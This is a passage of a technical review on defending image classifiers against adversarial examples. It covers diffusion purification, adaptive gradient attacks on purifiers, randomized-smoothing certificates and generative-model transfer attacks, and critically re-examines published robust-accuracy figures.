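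A purifier's performance also depends on its training data. In *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses* (2025), DiffPure's robust accuracy fell from 89.45% on CIFAR-10 to 69.0% when the same purifier was applied to CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in 100 classes. Some of that drop may be due to the harder task, but results also worsened when a purifier trained on CIFAR-100 was applied to CIFAR-10.

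Computing time matters more when someone has to purify often. Kayhan and Yan's gated purifier takes 8 to 15 seconds on average for an ordinary recording and 31 to 52 seconds for an attacked one, which is too slow to screen live calls. DiffPure took 4 to 10 seconds per portrait in *Fragile by Design*, so someone fine-tuning a generator on five portraits would need less than a minute to purify them, and would do it only once.

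## Does purification hold against an attacker who knows about it?

Purification holds only partly against an attacker who knows about it. Nie and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 70.64% in the first adaptive test of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Better attacks have since reduced that to between 40% and 50%, and to 17% on a measure that lets the attacker try many times. An unprotected classifier gets almost none of these images right, so purification helps, but much less than it first seemed to.

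### Gradients that hide a weakness

An adaptive attacker needs the gradient of the loss through the purifier, which is often hard to compute. Some purifiers contain steps without a useful derivative, some run for so many steps that computing the gradient takes more memory than the computer has, and most add random noise. An attack with a bad estimate of the gradient fails, so the defense appears robust even if a better attack would break it.

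In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed that this had happened with early purifiers. The attack that cut PixelDefend's accuracy to 9% ran the purifier normally but computed gradients as if the purifier had returned its input unchanged, a method called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). BPDA was less effective against Defense-GAN, succeeding on 45% of MNIST digits. But Athalye and his colleagues also found that Defense-GAN's generator could produce images that resembled the clean digit and still fooled the classifier, so even a perfect projection onto the generator's range would have let some perturbations through.

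BPDA can also be too weak. Lee and Kim measured 81.45% accuracy for DiffPure under BPDA, far higher than under a better attack. Attacks that use exact gradients can fail too. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested a neural image compressor called Hyperprior on ImageNet. After 400 PGD steps with exact gradients at 4/255, accuracy was 78.92%, almost the same as without an attack. Replacing the compressor's gradients with random numbers gave 79.22%, so the exact gradients had carried no useful information. When Räber and colleagues instead used gradients from a second network trained to imitate the compressor, accuracy fell to 0.98%.

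### From 70.64% to the mid-forties

Nie and colleagues computed DiffPure's gradients with the adjoint method, which solves a second differential equation instead of storing every denoising step. This saves memory, but numerical errors can distort the gradients. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a surrogate process that removed the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps and so fitted in memory. They then tested the attacked image on the full purifier.

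| Attack on DiffPure, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD with EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack, surrogate gradients | 63.60% |
| PGD with EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.84% |

Changing only the gradients lowered accuracy by 27.5 percentage points. AutoAttack was 17 points weaker than PGD with EOT.

Attackers can also compute exact gradients by checkpointing. They save the image after each denoising step, then work backwards, recomputing one step at a time and applying the chain rule:

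$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_t}=\left(\frac{\partial x_{t-1}}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_{t-1}}.$$

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu reported mistakes in earlier programs that used this method in *DiffBreak* (2025). One was a rounding mismatch that made the backward calculation use slightly different time steps from the forward one. On a test image with DiffPure's usual settings, the error was as long as the gradient. Kassis and colleagues infer that the faulty gradient was nearly perpendicular to the correct one, but that doesn't follow, because two vectors of equal length whose difference is just as long are only 60 degrees apart. An error of this size could still weaken an attack considerably.

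They made several other corrections:

- They averaged gradients over up to 128 random draws, where earlier attacks used 10 to 20. The gradients became steadily more stable up to about 64 draws.
- They replayed the same random noise in the forward and backward calculations. This hardly matters for DiffPure but can matter for purifiers that use the noise in other ways.
- For guided purifiers, which use the original input to steer each denoising step, they included the input's effect through the guidance. Earlier attacks had left it out.
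- They fixed a program that computed gradients for large denoising steps from images produced with small ones.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) ran a separate set of exact-gradient attacks in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They found that checkpointing kept memory use constant however many steps the purifier took, but doubled the computing time. The results below all use DiffPure with a WideResNet-28-10 classifier and a single purification of the final attacked image.

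| Study | Gradients | Images | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint | 512 | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Surrogate | 512 | 46.84% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact, 10 attack steps | 256 | 48.05% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact, 100 attack steps | 510 | 43.53% |

The last three figures have standard errors of two to three points, so their order means little. By this measure, most of the drop came from abandoning the adjoint method, and exact gradients added little to what Lee and Kim had already found. Kassis and colleagues got a larger effect when they chose the label by a vote over ten purified copies, with exact gradients leaving 39.45% accuracy and surrogate gradients 43.75%. They call this unequivocal proof that exact gradients are better, but the difference is 11 images out of 256.

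### Any error or a majority of errors

DiffPure adds random noise, so a classifier may get the same attacked image right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Kassis and colleagues therefore use two measures. Under the stricter one, the purifier fails on an image if the classifier gets any of ten purified copies wrong. Under the other, it fails only if the majority label across the ten copies is wrong. On ImageNet they used eight copies.

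With only 256 images per test, these figures have a noticeable sampling error. For a measured accuracy p on n images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},\qquad\text{for example}\qquad \sqrt{\frac{0.1719\times0.8281}{256}}=0.024.$$

The table gives 95% margins, which are about twice the standard error.

| Classifier behind DiffPure | Dataset and budget | Clean, majority vote | Attacked, no errors allowed | Attacked, majority vote |
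|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.02% | 17.19% ± 4.6 | 39.45% ± 6.0 |
| WideResNet-50-2 | ImageNet, 4/255 | 77.02% | 12.11% ± 4.0 | 29.69% ± 5.6 |
| DeiT-S | ImageNet, 4/255 | 77.34% | 21.09% ± 5.0 | 32.81% ± 5.8 |

The gap between the two measures is much larger than the sampling error. The two ImageNet classifiers have different architectures (DeiT-S is a vision transformer and WideResNet-50-2 is a convolutional network), but the majority-vote difference between them is not much larger than the sampling error.

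Lee and Kim's 46.84% accuracy is not directly comparable with the 17.19% figure, because both the classifier and the measure changed. An intermediate test by Kassis and colleagues helps separate the effects of these changes. They attacked for 20 steps, purified the final image 20 times and counted any error as a failure. Accuracy was 30.86% with WideResNet-28-10 and 35.16% with WideResNet-70-16, so the larger classifier does not explain the lower 17.19% figure. That figure comes from a longer attack of up to 100 steps that checks ten purified copies after every step, giving the attacker up to 1,000 chances per image.

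Whether this is the right measure depends on how people use the system. If the classifier errs on a fraction q of an image's purified copies, the chance of at least one error in k independent attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^k.$$

If a classifier gets an image wrong 7% of the time, it has about an even chance of getting it wrong at least once in ten attempts, but a vote over ten attempts would nearly always be correct. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one error in 1,000 attempts is 63%.

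Kassis and colleagues point out that someone sending spam or phishing pages can resubmit them as often as they like. The strict measure is reasonable in that case, because the attacker may need only one success. But a login system might lock after ten failed attempts, and some systems allow only one attempt. A defender could also compute the noise from the image with a secret key, so that identical copies always get the same result, but the attacker could then get new noise by changing one pixel by one brightness level.

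The strict measure also lacks a matching baseline. Kassis and colleagues report clean accuracy for a single purification (89.06% with WideResNet-70-16), but the classifier will sometimes misclassify an unattacked image at least once in ten purifications. In Du and colleagues' tests, clean accuracy rose from 88.82% with one purification to 93.33% when they combined 50, so at least some clean images fail on particular draws. Part of the accuracy loss attributed to the attack under the strict measure therefore comes from the purifier's own errors.

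Du and colleagues warn that stopping an attack at the first misclassified copy can exaggerate its success. They tested this on DiffAttack, an earlier attack designed for diffusion purifiers. The original DiffAttack paper reported 46.88% accuracy, but Du and colleagues measured 61.57% when they saved the attacked images and purified each one 50 times. Their own PGD attack reduced accuracy to 41.76% under the same procedure. Testing with a single purification is also unreliable. In three repeats on the same 60 images, accuracy ranged from 48.33% to 58.33% with one purification and from 55.00% to 58.33% with 50.

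But luck on repeated attempts doesn't explain everything. When Kassis and colleagues increased the number of copies per step from ten to 128, strict accuracy stayed at about 17% (17.58%). The images still counted as correct withstood up to 12,800 attempts, so they must fail extremely rarely. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 39.45% to 47.72%. Publishing each image's error rate over many draws would be more informative, since readers could then work out the accuracy for any number of attempts or votes.

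Much of the remaining protection depends on the attacker not knowing the noise, since Yuezhang and Wei found 23.7% accuracy when the noise was fixed. The size of the perturbation also matters. Du and colleagues measured 77.65% accuracy over 50 purifications on CIFAR-10 with a much smaller l2 budget of 0.5.

### Does the attack take over the purifier?

Kassis and colleagues also offer a theorem about why adaptive attacks work. They argue that the attack steers the diffusion model's score network, so that the purifier generates images from an adversarial distribution instead of the natural one.

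The proof starts with the probability of an error, averaged over every image x̂ that the purifier might produce from the input x:

$$Q(x)=\int P(\text{error}\mid\hat x)\;p(\hat x\mid x)\,d\hat x.$$

For any particular x̂, the classifier's probability of error is fixed. Changing x only changes how likely each x̂ is, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_x Q=\int P(\text{error}\mid\hat x)\;\nabla_x\,p(\hat x\mid x)\,d\hat x.$$

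Kassis and colleagues conclude that the attack targets the purifier rather than the classifier. But to compute the gradient, they rewrite it as an average over the purifier's random noise r:

$$\nabla_x Q=\mathbb{E}_r\left[J_r(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_{\hat x}P(\text{error}\mid\hat x)\right].$$

Here J_r is the matrix of derivatives of the purified image with respect to the input. In this form, the classifier's gradient gives the changes the attacker wants in the purified image, and J_r determines how to change the input to produce them. Since the two expressions are equal, neither can show that one component is the attack's real target.

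The theorem also describes the attack as modifying the score network's parameters, but the attacker changes only the image. The derivation would work equally well for a mean filter or any other smooth operation in front of the classifier. It doesn't involve the perturbation budget, so it can't show how far a change of 8/255 can move the purified image. It also doesn't show that the purified image is off the manifold, since the purifier might produce a natural picture that the classifier gets wrong.

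Räber and colleagues found that attacks on their most realistic compressors changed the details that the compressors invented, but the results still looked realistic to people. To test whether the same thing happens with a diffusion purifier, researchers could show the purified images to people or to an independently trained classifier. If the attack had made the purifier turn a cat into a dog, the second classifier should usually label it a dog too. If only the original classifier gets the image wrong, its own weaknesses are still part of the problem.

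The experiments in *DiffBreak* support the narrower claim that an attack needs only ordinary gradients, provided they are computed correctly. Kassis and colleagues found that adding DiffAttack's extra loss terms gave no advantage on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under majority vote was 39.45% with or without them. On ImageNet with DeiT-S, DiffAttack was the weaker attack, leaving 42.21% accuracy compared with 32.81% for the attack without the extra terms.

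### Low-frequency changes with a perceptual limit

A majority vote gives DiffPure some resistance to pixel-bounded attacks, so Kassis and colleagues designed another attack to defeat it. They pass the image through a series of smoothing filters and optimise a separate set of filter weights for every pixel. They also optimise a direct change δ to the image, which the filters spread over neighbouring pixels. The resulting perturbation is mostly low-frequency.

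Instead of limiting the change to each pixel, they limit LPIPS, a distance between the features that a trained network extracts from two images. The attack minimises

$$\ell(x_{adv},y)+c\cdot\max\{\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x_{adv})-0.05,\;0\},$$

where ℓ is low when the classifier errs on the purified images and c is a large constant. Kassis and colleagues discard any result that exceeds the limit of 0.05.

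The attack left at most 3.13% accuracy in each of the ten combinations of purifier, dataset and classifier. The highest accuracy was for DiffPure with WideResNet-70-16 on CIFAR-10, where 128 purified copies voted. The attack at 8/255 had left 47.72% with the same classifier and number of votes. On ImageNet, DiffPure's accuracy was 0.00% with all three classifiers. Adversarial training didn't help, since an adversarially trained WideResNet-28-10 behind DiffPure kept only 0.78%.

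These results show that voting doesn't protect against every change that is hard to notice. The new attack uses low frequencies but also has no fixed pixel limit, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from the low frequencies. A fair comparison would give an ordinary high-frequency attack the same LPIPS limit. Kassis and colleagues also tested an attack that bends the image. It defeated all the systems too, but it obviously damaged ImageNet pictures.

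They regard the LPIPS limit as a guarantee that the changes are imperceptible, because earlier studies had calibrated it. That claim may be too strong, because LPIPS relies on a neural network, and an attacker who optimises against it might find changes that people notice despite a low LPIPS score. A test with human viewers would settle whether the changes to these images are noticeable.

### Defences developed since DiffPure

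One response is to add more noise. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, start from a much noisier image than DiffPure does, and correct the denoising so that the subject of the picture doesn't change. At each corrected step, the new image is a mixture:

$$\hat x_{i}=(1-w_i)\,\big(\text{ordinary denoising step}\big)+w_i\,(x_a+u).$$

Here x_a is the input, which may be an attacked image, and u is a random vector whose length lies between two limits. The weight w_i shrinks as denoising proceeds and reaches zero before the end. NADD also adds fresh noise during denoising.

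Nguyen and colleagues add u to keep the result from coming too close to the attacked image. But the target x_a + u still contains the whole perturbation, and its average over many random draws is the attacked image. An earlier guided purifier, GDMP, also pulled its output towards the input, and Lee and Kim reduced its accuracy to 24.06%, about half of DiffPure's. NADD may avoid this because its last steps omit the correction, which gives the denoiser a chance to remove what the correction brought back. The accompanying theorem bounds the distance from the input but does not cover the label.

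Nguyen and colleagues report 44.23% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, about two points above the previous best diffusion defence. They took the earlier figures from the original papers, so the defences did not all face the same attacks. AutoAttack was also much weaker than PGD with EOT against DiffPure, so 44.23% may be too high. NADD is easier to test, though, because it needs fewer than 38 denoising steps, which makes exact gradients practical to compute, and purifies an ImageNet image in 1.08 seconds, compared with 46.98 seconds for Lee and Kim's multi-stage purifier.

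Räber and colleagues studied compression instead. A neural compressor discards detail, and a realistic one then fills the gaps with plausible new detail, such as leaf-like texture on a tree. Its training loss rewards this realism as well as closeness to the original. In one of their compressors, CRDR, users can adjust the realism without changing the network. This makes it possible to compare two versions of the same defence under PGD at 4/255, on 5,000 ImageNet images:

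| PGD steps | Low realism | High realism |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 46.14% | 62.02% |
| 10 | 16.24% | 36.10% |
| 50 | 9.38% | 23.30% |
| 100 | 8.24% | 20.84% |
| 400 | 7.68% | 19.22% |

High realism helped at every attack length. This is partly because the realistic version had higher clean accuracy, but it also kept a larger share of that accuracy after 400 attack steps, 31% compared with 17%. With ordinary JPEG compression, the classifier got only 0.26% of attacked images right, so discarding fine detail is not enough against an informed attacker.

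Short attacks made purification look much more robust than it is. Räber and colleagues describe CRDR as comparable to diffusion purifiers because ten-step attacks left accuracy at 35.88% for CRDR and 38.71% for DiffPure. Du and colleagues later ran 50 steps of PGD with EOT against DiffPure on ImageNet and measured 22% accuracy with a ResNet-50. They used only 100 images, so the 95% margin of error is about eight points. The two defences may still be comparable, but at roughly 20% accuracy rather than 35% to 40%. CRDR is much faster, processing 100 images in 1.5 seconds.

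Another option is to retrain the diffusion model, as Li, Sun and colleagues do in *ADBM* (2024). They train it to recover clean images from noisy attacked images as well as noisy clean ones. This addresses the mismatch between training only on clean images and having to purify attacked ones. But the retrained model depends more on the type of attack than DiffPure does, and an attacker can still compute new perturbations through it.

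Du and colleagues' experiments cover DiffPure, another diffusion purifier and an energy-based purifier, which moves an image towards regions to which its model assigns higher probability. The experiments do not directly test NADD, CRDR or ADBM. In them, a version of the energy-based purifier adapted for exact gradients had 6.08% accuracy, compared with 54.90% under BPDA in the purifier's original evaluation.

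Kassis and colleagues found a similar problem in MimicDiffusion, which generates a new image from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its developers had reported 92.26% accuracy with WideResNet-70-16. The guidance is itself a gradient, and software doesn't compute gradients of gradients by default, so the earlier attacks had no useful signal. With the missing gradients restored, accuracy was 27.73% using a vote over 128 copies. DiffPure's accuracy was 47.72% with the same classifier, attack and number of copies.

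Some designers try to make adaptive attacks too slow to be practical. *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* (Yeh, Yu and Lu, 2025) combines two diffusion paths partly for this reason. Slowness can deter some attackers, but it is not lasting protection. Kassis and colleagues computed averaged gradients up to 41 times faster by purifying many copies in parallel, and an attacker can prepare perturbations long before using them.

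### A guarantee that doesn't need a manifold

All the accuracies so far are upper bounds, whereas randomised smoothing provides a lower bound. Let f be any classifier. The defender adds Gaussian noise η with standard deviation σ to the image many times and returns the most common label:

$$G(x)=\arg\max_c\;P_\eta\big[f(x+\eta)=c\big].$$

If f returns the label c with probability p greater than one half, then G returns c for every image closer to x in l2 distance than

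$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, for example, R is 0.58.

The proof considers the worst possible f. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy images. Among all classifiers that start with the same p, the one that loses the most votes has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability of returning c after the shift is

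$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right),$$

which stays above one half as long as δ is shorter than R. Every other f keeps at least as many votes.

The proof makes no assumption about natural images or the direction of a perturbation. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used this in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, where f is a diffusion denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier. They matched σ to a noise level the diffusion model had learned and removed the noise in a single step. A better denoiser raises p and so enlarges the guaranteed radius, but the guarantee is valid even with a bad one. It doesn't depend on the data manifold, though the manifold may help explain why the denoiser works.

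Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet for l2 perturbations up to 0.5, which is very small. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 color picture by one brightness level (1/255) gives an l2 length of 1.52. A radius of 0.5 therefore covers an l-infinity budget of only a third of a level, while the ImageNet attacks above used four levels.

Certification also takes a lot of computation because the defender has to estimate p from samples. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the defender can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.9993, which limits the radius to 3.2σ. With 100,000 copies, the limit rises to only 3.8σ. Nguyen and colleagues measured 4.13 seconds for 100 DiffPure steps on an H100 graphics processor. At that rate, 10,000 single-step denoisings would take about seven minutes per image without batching. Kassis and colleagues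 left certified defences out of their tests, citing the small radii and the number of samples.

The same theorem applies to DiffPure with a majority vote, because DiffPure also begins by adding Gaussian noise. At its usual CIFAR-10 setting, the noise is equivalent to σ = 0.17 on the scale from 0 to 1. If 99% of all possible purified copies of a clean image receive the correct label, no perturbation shorter than

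$$0.17\times2.33\approx0.40$$

can change the result of a vote over all those copies. A change of 8/255 in every value has a length of 1.74, more than ten times σ. Covering it would require p to be so close to 1 that no realistic number of samples could confirm it.

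## Do perturbations kept near the manifold transfer better and survive purification?

If perturbations transfer poorly and are easy to remove because they leave the data manifold, perturbations that stay near it should transfer well and survive purification. Several attacks test this by using a generative model to shape the perturbation. They often outperform pixel attacks in the same experiments, but their perturbations also tend to be larger and smoother, and either difference could explain the result. In the one experiment with a strict size limit, resizing the image gave about two thirds of the benefit of a generative model.

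### Attacking an autoencoder's latent code

The Latent Transfer Attack (LTA) of Shaar and colleagues has some of the most striking results. It encodes the clean image x with Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and adjusts the latent code z for 150 steps to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f(t(\mathrm{dec}(z))),\,y)\big]+\lambda\,\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\big(|\mathrm{dec}(z)_i-x_i|-\varepsilon,\;0\big).$$

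The first term rewards decoded images that fool the surrogate f after a random resizing and cropping t. The second term penalises pixel values that differ from the original by more than ε = 16/255, with a weight of λ = 10. Every ten steps, the attack slightly blurs the change it has made to the latent code.

The table shows success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The averages for the convolutional and transformer targets exclude the surrogate.

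| | LTA | Best pixel attack | DiffAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nine models, including the surrogate | 89.9% | 83.4% (P2FA) | 51.1% |
| Four convolutional targets | 90.9% | 94.5% (P2FA) | 50.0% |
| Four transformer targets | 86.5% | 72.8% (BFA) | 41.9% |
| ViT-B/16 alone | 71.3% | 49.5% (BFA) | 29.4% |
| Through DiffPure | 63.9% | 29.4% (ILPD) | 35.5% |

LTA's advantage in transfer comes entirely from the transformer targets, since P2FA did better on all four convolutional ones. The largest gap is for DiffPure, where LTA succeeded more than twice as often as any pixel attack. None of these attacks was adapted to the purifier.

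OPS, a stronger pixel attack, averaged 96% over seven targets, four of them transformers, in the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, which used the same surrogate architecture and a strict limit of 16/255. LTA averaged 88% on the same seven architectures. The gap is approximate because the two studies may have used different images and model weights. But a perturbation evidently doesn't need a generative model to transfer well from a convolutional network to a transformer.

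### The perturbations exceed their budget

Shaar and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the attacked images, a measure of distortion in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i^2\Big),$$

so a lower PSNR means a larger perturbation. If no value changes by more than 16/255, the mean squared change can't exceed (16/255)², and the PSNR must be at least

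$$-20\log_{10}\tfrac{16}{255}=24.05\ \text{dB}.$$

LTA's average is 22.26 dB with the ResNet-50 surrogate and 18.75 dB with VGG-16, so some of its images must exceed the stated budget. Shaar and colleagues don't make this calculation, but it follows from their figures.

A PSNR of 22.26 dB corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of 19.7/255 per value, compared with 11.5/255 for P2FA. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, LTA's typical change is 29.4/255, twice that of ILPD, the best pixel attack. VGG-16 is also the surrogate from which LTA transfers best, with an average success rate of 98.4%.

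Not all of this distortion is adversarial. Encoding and decoding an image without attacking it already gives a PSNR of 25.98 dB, or a typical change of 12.8/255. If this reconstruction error is unrelated to the adversarial change, their squares add up, which leaves

$$\frac{\sqrt{19.7^2-12.8^2}}{255}\approx\frac{15}{255}$$

for the adversarial part with ResNet-50. That is still about 30% larger than P2FA's perturbation. LTA would have an advantage in size even if reconstruction did nothing to help fool the classifier.

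Average success stayed between about 89.5% and 89.9% as the nominal budget increased from 4/255 to 32/255. Shaar and colleagues take this to mean that smaller budgets can give comparable transfer. But a strict budget of 4/255 would require a PSNR of at least 36.1 dB, and the autoencoder's reconstruction error alone puts the PSNR well below that.

This is probably because the penalty is too weak. If every pixel value exceeded the budget by 4/255, the penalty would be only 10 × 4/255 = 0.16. Lowering the surrogate's probability for the correct class from 1% to 0.1% improves the other term by 2.3, so the penalty does little to keep the perturbation within the budget.

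Size also matters for purification. Yuezhang and Wei found that a diffusion purifier's compression rate hardly changed with perturbation size, up to 16/255. If the same holds for LTA, a perturbation 1.7 times as long leaves a remainder 1.7 times as long.

### Smoother perturbations transferred less

Shaar and colleagues attribute LTA's success to its low-frequency perturbations. On 100 images, LTA's perturbations had a larger share of their energy in low frequencies than those of any other attack they tested. They argue that different architectures are all sensitive to smooth changes, and that purifiers have trouble separating such changes from the image.

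Their own ablation gives little support to the claim about transfer. It compares versions of LTA with and without random transformations, the budget penalty and smoothing of the latent code. Here the versions are in order of increasing distortion:

| Version | PSNR | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction without an attack | 25.98 dB | 10.2% |
| Penalty and smoothing | 23.09 dB | 81.9% |
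| Smoothing | 22.98 dB | 82.0% |
| Transformations, penalty and smoothing (default) | 22.26 dB | 89.9% |
| Transformations and smoothing | 22.06 dB | 90.3% |
| Penalty | 20.24 dB | 96.5% |
| None of the three | 19.87 dB | 96.8% |
| Transformations and penalty | 19.76 dB | 98.2% |
| Transformations | 19.31 dB | 98.1% |

Success rises with distortion in every row except the last, where it falls by 0.1 points. Smoothing alone lowered success from 96.8% to 82.0%, and stronger smoothing lowered it further. Smoothing should have raised success if low frequencies were the main reason for transfer, but it also made the perturbations smaller, so we can't tell from this experiment how low frequencies affect transfer at a fixed perturbation size.

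It is also doubtful that LTA's images are close to the manifold of natural photographs. The latent code for a 256 by 256 picture contains 4,096 numbers, whereas most estimates of ImageNet's intrinsic dimension are below 50. The decoder can therefore produce many images that don't look like photographs.

People noticed LTA's changes about as easily as those of a pixel attack. Eight participants judged whether single images were original or modified. They judged 91.5% of clean images to be original, compared with 19.0% of LTA's images, 19.2% of those from GI-FGSM, a pixel attack, and 57.0% of DiffAttack's. LTA's images were also about as far from natural ones as the best pixel attack's when measured by FID, which compares the features of two sets of images (96.9 and 95.8). Unattacked reconstructions scored 34.6.

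### A strict budget and a choice of manifolds

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026) report a better-controlled experiment in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*. Their method, Manifold-Anchored Bilevel Transfer (MABT), limits each perturbation to an l-infinity norm of 0.03, slightly less than 8/255. They tested it on 5,000 images that are classified correctly without an attack, so ordinary errors should not inflate the success rates.

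MABT adds two components to an existing attack. The first is an operator P, which processes the attacked image before the surrogate sees it, so that the attack maximises

$$L\big(f(P(x+\delta)),\,y\big).$$

P is supposed to pull the image towards the manifold, so that changes P removes don't help the attack. By default, P only shrinks the image to 90% of its width and height and enlarges it again. The second component is a better starting perturbation, which MABT finds using three slightly altered copies of the surrogate.

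MABT raised the average success rate from 22.5% to 39.3% across 16 combinations of existing methods with a ResNet-50 surrogate. The table shows how much each component contributes when the attack is PGD.

| Attack | Twelve targets | Three transformer targets |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 15.2% | 8.0% |
| With the starting perturbation | 20.0% | 8.4% |
| With the operator | 20.2% | 9.7% |
| With both | 28.6% | 12.1% |

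The operator therefore helps at a fixed l-infinity budget, which LTA's results could not show. But the gain on transformers was small in this test. With GAA, a stronger attack than PGD, MABT raised the attack success rate on the transformers from 14.0% to 28.5%.

To see whether the manifold is responsible, we can look at what happens when P changes. Liu and colleagues tried seven operators with PGD, all combined with the better starting perturbation:

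| Operator | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 20.0% |
| DnCNN, a trained denoising network | 21.3% |
| OFA-S, a compact diffusion model | 25.4% |
| Removal of high frequencies | 25.9% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 28.6% |
| Shrinking and enlarging | 28.6% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 32.7% |
| Tiny-SD, a smaller diffusion model | 33.1% |

The two best operators are diffusion models, as the manifold account predicts. But shrinking and enlarging the image, an operation that contains no information about natural images, adds 8.6 points, compared with 13.0 for Tiny-SD. Reducing the number of brightness levels does as well as resizing. DnCNN and OFA-S learned from images, yet they help less than either of these simple operations.

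Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the operators that need little compute only approximate a projection onto the manifold. These operators may instead help in the same way as the input transformations in other transfer attacks. A perturbation that must work after resizing can't rely on exact pixel alignment, whether or not it is on the manifold. The extra 4 to 5 points from the two best diffusion models are the best evidence here for a benefit from the manifold itself, though those models also change the image more thoroughly than resizing does.

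MABT's final image doesn't have to be near the manifold either, because the attack uses the operator P in its loss but doesn't apply it to the output x + δ. Liu and colleagues support their geometric explanation by showing that MABT shifts other models' internal features further than earlier attacks do, but any attack that transfers well should have this effect.

Perturbations under the same l-infinity limit can also differ in l2 norm. Both PGD and MABT take ten final steps, but MABT starts from a perturbation that may already have used up to 0.018 of the 0.03 allowed. More of its pixel values could therefore end at the limit, giving it a larger l2 norm. Comparing the l2 norms would show whether this matters.

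MABT's results against defences don't show any special resistance to removal. MABT raised PGD's average success against five defences from 12.6% to 22.2%, a slightly smaller relative gain than without a defence. None of the five was a diffusion purifier.

### Attacks built on diffusion models

DiffAttack also searches a generative model's latent space. It converts the image part of the way to noise, then changes the noisy latent code so that the denoised picture fools the surrogate. It tries to spread the diffusion model's attention away from the labelled object, on the theory that misleading one model's recognition will mislead others. Another loss term preserves the picture's layout.

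The method introduced in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* does not limit how much a pixel can change. In one example in the paper, the largest change was 0.84 of the brightness range, compared with 0.063 for the pixel attacks.

DiffAttack transfers better than some pixel attacks and worse than others. In its original tests with a ResNet-50 surrogate, it reduced other models' average accuracy to 39.2%, compared with 40.9% for the best single pixel attack. With VGG-19, however, a combination of three pixel techniques reduced accuracy to 26.2%, while DiffAttack reduced it to 38.2%. As with LTA, a larger change to the image gave better transfer. Without its layout controls, DiffAttack reduced accuracy to 25.5%, but the perceptual distance LPIPS nearly doubled, from 0.150 to 0.279.

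Shaar and colleagues tested eight attacks with a ResNet-50 surrogate. DiffAttack had the lowest average transfer but survived DiffPure better than every pixel attack. They conclude that a generative prior is not enough for strong transfer. The result is also hard to reconcile with the usual geometric account, which attributes poor transfer and easy removal to the same cause, since a perturbation can evidently be specific to one model and still be hard to purify.

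The original DiffAttack tests point the same way about pixel attacks. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* reports how much accuracy each attack lost its hold on when DiffPure was added, and by that measure DiffAttack did best. Adding this recovery to the accuracy before purification gives a different order. These figures are for Inception-v3 as both surrogate and classifier:

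| Attack | Accuracy without purification | Recovery with DiffPure | Accuracy with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM (pixel) | 0.2% | 52.4 points | 52.6% |
| S2I-FGSM (pixel) | 0.0% | 47.0 points | 47.0% |
| NCF (colour) | 17.4% | 14.8 points | 32.2% |
| DiffAttack | 13.9% | 13.9 points | 27.8% |
| PI-FGSM (pixel) | 0.0% | 21.5 points | 21.5% |

PI-FGSM, a pixel attack with a limit of 16/255, did the most damage after purification. Its changes were far more visible than DiffAttack's, with an LPIPS of 0.368 compared with 0.126. NCF, which recolours parts of the image without a diffusion model, came close to DiffAttack. NCF's changes may survive purification simply because they are large and smooth, or because they stay near the manifold, since a recoloured photograph can still look natural.

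HAM, a newer attack from *Beyond Single-Point Perturbation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives similar results. It changes the latent code at every denoising step instead of only once, and is designed to keep each intermediate code close to the manifold. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, HAM's average success rate on nine other models was 66.6%, compared with 60.4% for DiffAttack and 45.4% for DIM, the better of two pixel attacks. After purification with DiffPure, HAM's success rate was 83.9%, slightly below NCF's 84.1%.

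After purification with DiffPure, the two pixel attacks still succeeded 26.8% (DIM) and 54.3% (TIM) of the time. TIM smooths the gradient before each step, so its higher success rate could be due to its perturbations having lower frequencies. But the same two techniques were about equally easy to purify in the DiffAttack tests, where accuracy after purification was 55.6% for TI-FGSM and 52.6% for DI-FGSM.

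HAM's success rates include images that the models misclassify even without an attack, which make up about 12% of images on average. For the purified results, DiffPure's error rate on clean images would be a more useful baseline. Results for the same attack can also differ widely between test setups. DiffAttack's success rate after DiffPure purification is 78.0% in the HAM study and 35.5% in the LTA study, although both used a ResNet-50 surrogate.

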